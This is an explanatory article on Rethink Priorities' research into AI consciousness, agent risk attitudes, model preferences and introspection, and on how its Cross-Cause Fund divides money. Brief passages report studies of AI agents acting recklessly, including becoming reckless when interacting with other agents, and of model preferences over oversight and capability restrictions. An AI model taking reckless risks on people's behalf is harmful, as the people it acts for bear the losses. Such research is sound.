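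Another commenter, OscarD, thought that current theories of consciousness are too poor to move anyone far from their prior. Muñoz Morán suggested that the model could include this view as another stance, on which every feature is very weak evidence. A later comment under *digital consciousness model results and key takeaways* said the project felt somewhat like "cargo cult science", which has the form of science without the substance, though the commenter called this harsher than their actual view. The criticism has some force, because the statistics can show what follows from the team's assumptions but can't improve the theories of consciousness.

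The team checked that the model's results for humans, chickens and ELIZA were sensible, but Shiller said they would probably have reconsidered the prior if those results had been implausible across the board. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be. Grilo proposed adding foetuses and infants of different ages, and Adrià Moret, one of the model's authors, liked the idea.

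Grilo also pointed out that a conscious AI might have very little welfare. Shiller agreed, and said that nobody should plug the model's results directly into a rough cost-effectiveness calculation. So the DCM can't yet be used in cost-effectiveness estimates for AI the way the welfare ranges can for hens.

### Newer data and a second model

*The Economist* used the DCM in an interactive article on 20 August 2026. According to a note in Shiller and colleagues' paper, the article kept the January model and its indicators but used updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Any difference between its figures and January's may partly reflect the new calibration, so it wouldn't by itself show that AI systems have become more or less likely to be conscious.

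A month later, Muñoz Morán published a related model with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026). *From cacophony to hierarchy* sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which they locate it: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. The model reuses the DCM's ratings of support and demandingness for 37 indicators, but converts them so that each indicator carries more weight.

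They then scored language models twice, as an optimist might and as a sceptic might, using illustrative scores not based on a survey. The optimist's scores gave 0.397 and the sceptic's gave 0.005. On the optimist's scores, language models pass almost completely on behaviour and computation and fail on the other three levels, so weighting the five levels equally gives roughly two-fifths. Moving most of the weight to the first two levels raised the result to 0.793, and moving most of it to the last two lowered it to 0.099. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where consciousness comes from, which better data on language models would not settle.

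Better data can still reduce the remaining uncertainty. The DCM's January results counted against consciousness in language models under global workspace theory. Chandaria and colleagues describe 2026 work by Gurnee and co-authors that found something like a global workspace inside a current model, with limited capacity and widely available contents. However, it operates only within a single pass through the network, and several other theories of consciousness require information to loop back.

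### Whose attitude to risk should an AI agent follow?

The team also studies AI agents, systems that act for people with little supervision. Suppose an agent is booking a trip. A tight connection would save $200, but there is a 10% chance that the traveller misses it and ends up $1,500 worse off. An agent that maximises expected value would book it, because the average saving is $30, but many travellers would rather pay the extra $200.

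Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Muñoz Morán examined such choices in three papers, collected as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. According to *Research Publications*, the AI Cognition Initiative's list of its work, the papers cover the relationship between users and their AIs, the liability of developers, and technical ways to match an agent to its user. The broad aim is for agents to follow their users' differing attitudes to risk, within ethical limits that protect everyone else. A traveller can reasonably accept the risk of missing a flight, but the case for limits is much stronger when other people would bear the loss, as when an agent takes risks with a power grid.

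The papers consider three technical methods. Imitation learning trains the agent to copy choices that people have made, prompting describes the desired attitude in the agent's instructions, and preference modelling estimates the attitude behind someone's choices. Imitation learning and preference modelling may struggle with rare, serious risks, because people's everyday choices are weak evidence of how they would want an agent to handle a disaster.

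A follow-up project by the AI Cognition Initiative aims to measure how reckless AI systems are and to give them attitudes to risk that persist when users try to override them. It will also test whether cautious agents become reckless when they interact with other agents.

### Do language models have preferences?

An attitude to risk is a pattern in how someone trades one thing for another, and language models may not have stable patterns of this kind. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Luhan Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck tested eight models on trade-offs that might matter to an AI, involving resource cuts, capability restrictions and oversight. Of the 48 combinations they analysed, 5 (10.4%) showed meaningfully coherent preferences, 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off, and the other 17 fell in between.

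The authors conclude that current systems lack unified preferences, and worry about using them for complex value judgements. The result makes it harder to take a single stated preference at face value. But *Research Publications* doesn't name the eight models or say when the team tested them, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to systems in late 2026. Models may also have learned in training to give standard answers to questions about their own interests, which could hide a preference as well as imitate one.

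### Shiller on introspection

Shiller doubts that language models can reliably report on their own internal states. If they could, researchers could ask them about their preferences and experiences. In *Skepticism about Introspection in Large Language Models*, he argues that training doesn't reward introspection, that any such ability probably wouldn't generalise, and that a model has no clear basis for identifying itself. He thinks the results of existing experiments, including some that alter a model's internal activity, can be explained without assuming that the model represents its own states. He accepts that deliberate training might produce real introspection.

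Several papers from early 2026 bear on his case. They use a method called concept injection, in which researchers find the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, add it while the model is working on something else, and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. Chandaria and colleagues consider this better evidence than a model's unprompted talk about its feelings, which may only copy how humans talk. With concept injection, the cause is inside the network and the researchers know what it is.

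Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters could detect concepts they had injected into its internal activity. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity clearly showed the injection. When the researchers first showed it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they had injected, up from 0.61 bits to 1.05. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong.

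*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how such detection works. The injected concept activates features in earlier layers of the network, and these suppress features in later layers that would otherwise produce the answer "No". The circuit is missing from the base model and appears mainly during later training that teaches the model to favour some answers over others.

This weakens Shiller's argument from incentives, since the ability can evidently emerge without anyone training for it. The experiments also make it hard to argue that injection simply biases models towards saying yes. Shiller's doubts about generalisation have held up better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation is several separate circuits, each with a narrow ability, and finds no evidence of a general mechanism. A model that can detect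 an artificial disturbance may still be unable to say whether it is suffering.

### Counting and evaluating digital minds

Shiller has also tried to forecast how many "digital minds" there will be, meaning AI systems with enough agency, personality and intelligence to merit moral consideration. *The Scale of Digital Minds* estimates this from demand, by predicting how widely people will adopt AI for particular uses, and from supply, by projecting how many chips companies will make and how efficient those chips will be. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one set of assumptions is wrong, but agreement wouldn't show that the systems deserve moral consideration.

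The total also depends on what counts as one mind. Chandaria and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's question of whether a mind would be the model, a copy that serves one user, or a single conversation. If each conversation counts, one popular model could amount to millions of minds.

In *Worrisome Trends for Digital Minds Evaluations*, Shiller argues that it may get harder to tell whether such systems matter morally. Evaluators need to know how a system works inside as well as how it behaves, but competition is making companies more secretive. Developers are also trying new designs quickly, and AI systems may create designs too complex for people to understand. The DCM already shows part of the problem. The researchers behind it chose 2024 models partly because experts understood them well enough to judge, though the researchers did not consider these models the best candidates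 for AI consciousness.

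## How do they build and publish their models, and does their background bias the results?

WIT starts from a choice a funder faces and works backwards to the philosophical questions behind it, as Rethink Priorities explained when it introduced the team. Where possible, the researchers improve the tools a funder already uses, because the funder may never adopt a new one. They write their assumptions down as numbers or ranges, run a simulation, and then vary the inputs. Varying the inputs can help even when nobody agrees on the right ones. For example, if cage-free campaigns ranked first whether a hen's welfare range was 0.05 or 0.5, a funder could stop arguing about the range.

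In *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, Davis argues that everyone who allocates money is modelling, even if they think they aren't, because ignoring a question means answering it implicitly. Davis would rather make the answers explicit so people can see how much depends on them.

In the 2024 question session held by Fischer and colleagues, Shiller said that academics are under pressure to answer only in ways they can fully defend. They have to explain why their approach is better than others that would give a different result, which slows progress on very large questions. Shiller has grown more comfortable with provisional answers, even ones that depend on questionable assumptions, and prefers giving them to working only on simpler problems.

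Fischer said the team was still working out when a project is good enough, and that the answer often depends on funding. The researchers generally wrap up once they have done enough to help the people making decisions. For example, they began working out exact equations for their extinction model but never polished them, because they had already learned the main lessons from simulations. They publish in academic journals only when that might inform later decisions.

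This approach gets answers to funders sooner but removes some checks. A journal referee might have caught the slip in Clatterbuck's chicken example or the conflicting dates in Bernard's post on forecasting.

### What outsiders can check

By November 2024, Rethink Priorities had posted code on GitHub for much of the team's work, including the welfare ranges, the risk-aversion models and the Moral Parliament. GitHub showed open-source licences for some of the organisation's other projects but none for these, so outsiders could read the code but might not have had clear permission to reuse it.

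Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for the Cross-Cause Fund, a pooled fund launched in May 2026, links to the assumptions behind each ethical outlook, the cost-effectiveness estimates for each recipient, and a log of changes and errors. It doesn't mention a public repository for the program that uses the assumptions and estimates to divide the money. Donors can still run the model with their own assumptions through the Donor Compass, an online tool with a four-question quiz and an advanced mode.

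Publishing the inputs has exposed at least one mistake. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a report on the first payout, Vasco Grilo asked how the team had estimated how many hens cage-free campaigns help per dollar. Duffy had combined two estimates for The Humane League, giving them equal weight. One was a range of 2 to 44 hens from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities. The other started from The Humane League's own figure of 2. Duffy multiplied that by 6 to 15 because it excluded how far the campaigns speed up the move to cage-free housing, then cut the result by 70% because new money probably achieves less than past money did. The combined estimate averaged 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The published document had given the top of the range as 22, and Duffy corrected it.

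Grilo then asked whether the first estimate should be cut too, since it also described past spending. Cutting both by 70% would roughly halve the average, to about 5 hens per dollar. Duffy had called the 70% a rough guess and said other factors matter more to the fund's decisions.

At launch, the model cut the estimated benefits of every fund outside AI safety by 40%, in case AI causes a catastrophe or makes current projects pointless. Davis was similarly open about the source of this figure, saying in a comment under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement that it came from informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies, and from Davis's own judgement. Davis also said that raising the cut to 90% would make little difference to the share for animals but would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear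 weapons.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund divides money

The Cross-Cause Fund shows how these inputs become a decision. At launch it covered eight existing funds: two for global health, three for animals, and one each for AI safety, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Rethink Priorities estimated what each fund achieves in its own units, such as years of human life saved or years of chicken suffering avoided. Each kind of benefit has a result for every combination of six time periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and eight "risk profiles", or ways of treating uncertain outcomes. One profile uses the plain expected value, and another multiplies all harms by five, according to Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*.

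The model then scores each fund under a range of worldviews (14 at launch). A worldview is a set of assumptions about how much each kind of benefit counts, how much later benefits count, and which risk profile to use. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example that values only humans, uses expected value without adjusting for risk, and discounts later periods, down to a weight of 0.1 after 500 years. GiveWell's fund scores 20,024 points, of which about 12,900 come from life-years saved, mostly in the first five years. The extinction-risk funds have benefits of around 10³² life-years in the last period, which still gives about 10³¹ points at a weight of 0.1, so Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund, would get all of a $10 million budget.

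The ranking reverses if the donor distrusts the most optimistic results. In this profile, outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight. The weight then falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th.

| Fund | Score at expected value | Score when distrusting the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
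| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Nearly all the expected benefit of the three catastrophic-risk funds comes from a few very good outcomes. If those outcomes are excluded, the funds are expected to do more harm than good, and the model allocates the whole $10 million to GiveWell. Rethink Priorities admits that the threshold for this profile is a judgement call and that a different one would have changed the results.

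The rule for combining worldviews matters just as much. If a donor has 80% credence in the distrustful worldview and 20% in the one that takes expected value at face value, dividing a $10 million budget by credence gives $8 million to GiveWell and $2 million to Sentinel Bio. Averaging the scores instead gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still enormous. On the figures in the table, Sentinel Bio would get the whole budget under this rule if the donor had more than about 4.4% credence in the worldview that favours it.

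For the real fund, Rethink Priorities assumed a budget of $200 million and allocated it in 100 steps of $2 million. Each time a fund received money, its score fell, because the best opportunities tend to get funded first. The model repeated this under nine aggregation methods and averaged the results, weighting each by the organisation's credence in that method.

At launch, animal welfare received 46% of the fund, according to Chris Leong, a commenter who doubted it should get so much. A chart on the fund's homepage shows the full split, which changes as Rethink Priorities revises the model. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the organisation explains the large share for animals by the number that might suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It also asks donors to treat the split as a best current answer,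 not a measurement.

The assumed budget is far larger than the money received so far. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first payout was just over $700,000, less than half of one $2 million step. Rethink Priorities wants donors to think of themselves as part of a "megadonor", since the best split depends on the total given. That makes sense if other donors follow the same plan. If they don't, the fund may be spreading its money more widely than its actual budget justifies.

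The model has also changed considerably since May. By November 2026 it used six aggregation methods instead of nine, and treated the chance that an animal matters at all separately from how much it matters if it does. This lets a cautious donor treat helping a chicken as a gamble. The model had also replaced the single discount with an AI multiplier for each fund, which can be above or below 1. At launch, the organisation promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, but in November it was still telling readers to check back soon. This is a significant gap because the team's method relies on varying the inputs.

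### The cluelessness objection

Mogensen's paper "Maximal Cluelessness", which a reader raised with the team in 2024, challenges the use of such calculations for the far future because the evidence may not support any particular probability. Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 40% to 60% chance of improving the far future, and would otherwise make it worse by the same amount. The project is worth funding at 60% but not at 40%, and the donor has no reason to prefer one figure to another.

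A simulation needs specific numbers, so it must draw them from some distribution within that range. If the draws average 51%, the expected gain is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the stakes. With a trillion lives at stake, that is 20 billion lives, and the whole gain comes from choosing a distribution the donor had no evidence for.

Shiller conceded to Fischer and colleagues' questioner that he had no compelling answer. He said the team had hesitated to impose a specific distribution on such radical uncertainty, but he defended doing so as reasonable for practical purposes. He expected philosophers to find a solution without such radical implications and saw no need to stop comparing causes in the meantime. He also accepted that the tools may be useful only to people who think there is still work to do on cause prioritisation. This is a reason to carry on but doesn't answer Mogensen's argument. The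 questioner's conclusion that donors should fund projects at random doesn't clearly follow either, because if no option ranks above another, a random choice is no better than a deliberate one.

The Cross-Cause Fund limits the problem by including worldviews that ignore the far future. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Each worldview now also has a "cluelessness factor" for each period, which can exclude effects when nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. But the researchers still have to choose the factors and the credences.

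Grilo argued that the problem affects near-term projects too. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens need and how many eggs people buy. This changes the area of cropland, and so the number of ants and termites in the soil. Using welfare ranges from Fischer's book, Grilo estimated that the effect on these insects is much larger than the effect on hens, but couldn't tell whether it was good or bad. Duffy replied in a comment on the Rethink Priorities announcement that the model leaves out these indirect effects because the team has no framework for treating them equally across all projects.

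Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years ahead. Duffy answered that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, whereas even the direction of the effect on soil animals is unknown. That is a practical reason to treat the two differently, but what the model counts then depends partly on what other researchers have already studied.

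Duffy also acknowledged a weakness in the far-future estimates, which largely assume the "time of perils". Muñoz Morán had already shown how much depends on this assumption. The team adopted it partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people working on catastrophic risks accept it. Duffy hopes to add other paths for risk, and perhaps a discount like Bernard's for forecasts that get worse with time.

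### The dispute over backgrounds

In November 2024 Nick Laing, a reader sympathetic to global health work, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team leaned towards animals. Shiller had spent five years as a web developer at The Humane League, animals had long been central to Fischer's work, Muñoz Morán had founded an online Animal Welfare Library in 2022, and Clatterbuck had studied animal minds. Laing thought Moss had the least background of this kind and conceded that he might be overstating the overall claim.

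Moss called this cherry-picking, because the researchers had worked on many other subjects. Of Moss's 124 projects at Rethink Priorities over the previous three years, 112 were about longtermism or the effective altruism movement as a whole. But Laing had already made an exception for Moss, so the figure was weak evidence against the point about Fischer and Shiller. Moss was more sympathetic to the worry that a small team drawn from effective altruism might lack people at both extremes of the key debates.

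Laing returned to the subject on 22 May 2026, two days after the fund launched, and argued that the stakes were higher now that donors' money was involved. Laing had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests from their public work. Half had been strong advocates for animals, Laing wrote, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Laing also wanted Rethink Priorities to disclose more. The organization had done commissioned research on lead exposure before choosing a fund that addresses it, and Davis had once helped manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which was due to get 13% of donations.

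Davis replied under the Rethink Priorities announcement that no effective altruist organisation, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that his organisation publishes its assumptions for this reason. He confirmed the links Laing had mentioned and added others, including two former staff members at the lead fund. But the researchers on Laing's list were not the project's main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher. Davis, who chose some of the inputs, including the aggregation methods, had previously started a global health charity. Global health staff also commented on the assumptions.

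Laing felt slightly misled because the fund's website linked to WIT's staff page and did not seem to name van Schoubroeck. The confusion was understandable, since Rethink Priorities names the teams behind the fund but doesn't say who made which decision.

Davis asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Someone who suspects the welfare range for hens is too high can look it up, argue against it, and use the Donor Compass to see how a lower value would change the results. Davis also said that people from all three cause areas had accused the organisation of favouring the others. Laing replied that excellent economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman had often reached nearly opposite conclusions, so it was fair to ask who was making perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Davis liked the comparison and wished other groups were building similar models so people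 could compare the results.

Laing's evidence shows that several researchers had commitments to animals before they joined, but it doesn't show that any particular number is too high. Davis's answer works for numbers in the model. It is weaker for funds and effects that the team left out, and the staff's experience did influence what to leave out. Rethink Priorities says it excluded areas it lacked the experience to vet, and Davis counted the earlier research on lead as a reason to include the lead fund.

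The disclosed conflicts of interest are also relevant to which funds were included. Six of the eight original funds belong to organisations that have given grants to Rethink Priorities, and a seventh belongs to GiveWell, which has paid it for research. The published statement lists no such tie for the eighth, Sentinel Bio. These ties span all three cause areas, so they don't suggest a bias towards animals, but they could make familiar funds more likely to be included than unfamiliar ones. Although donors can give hens less weight in the Donor Compass, they can't use it to compare funds that the researchers never assessed.
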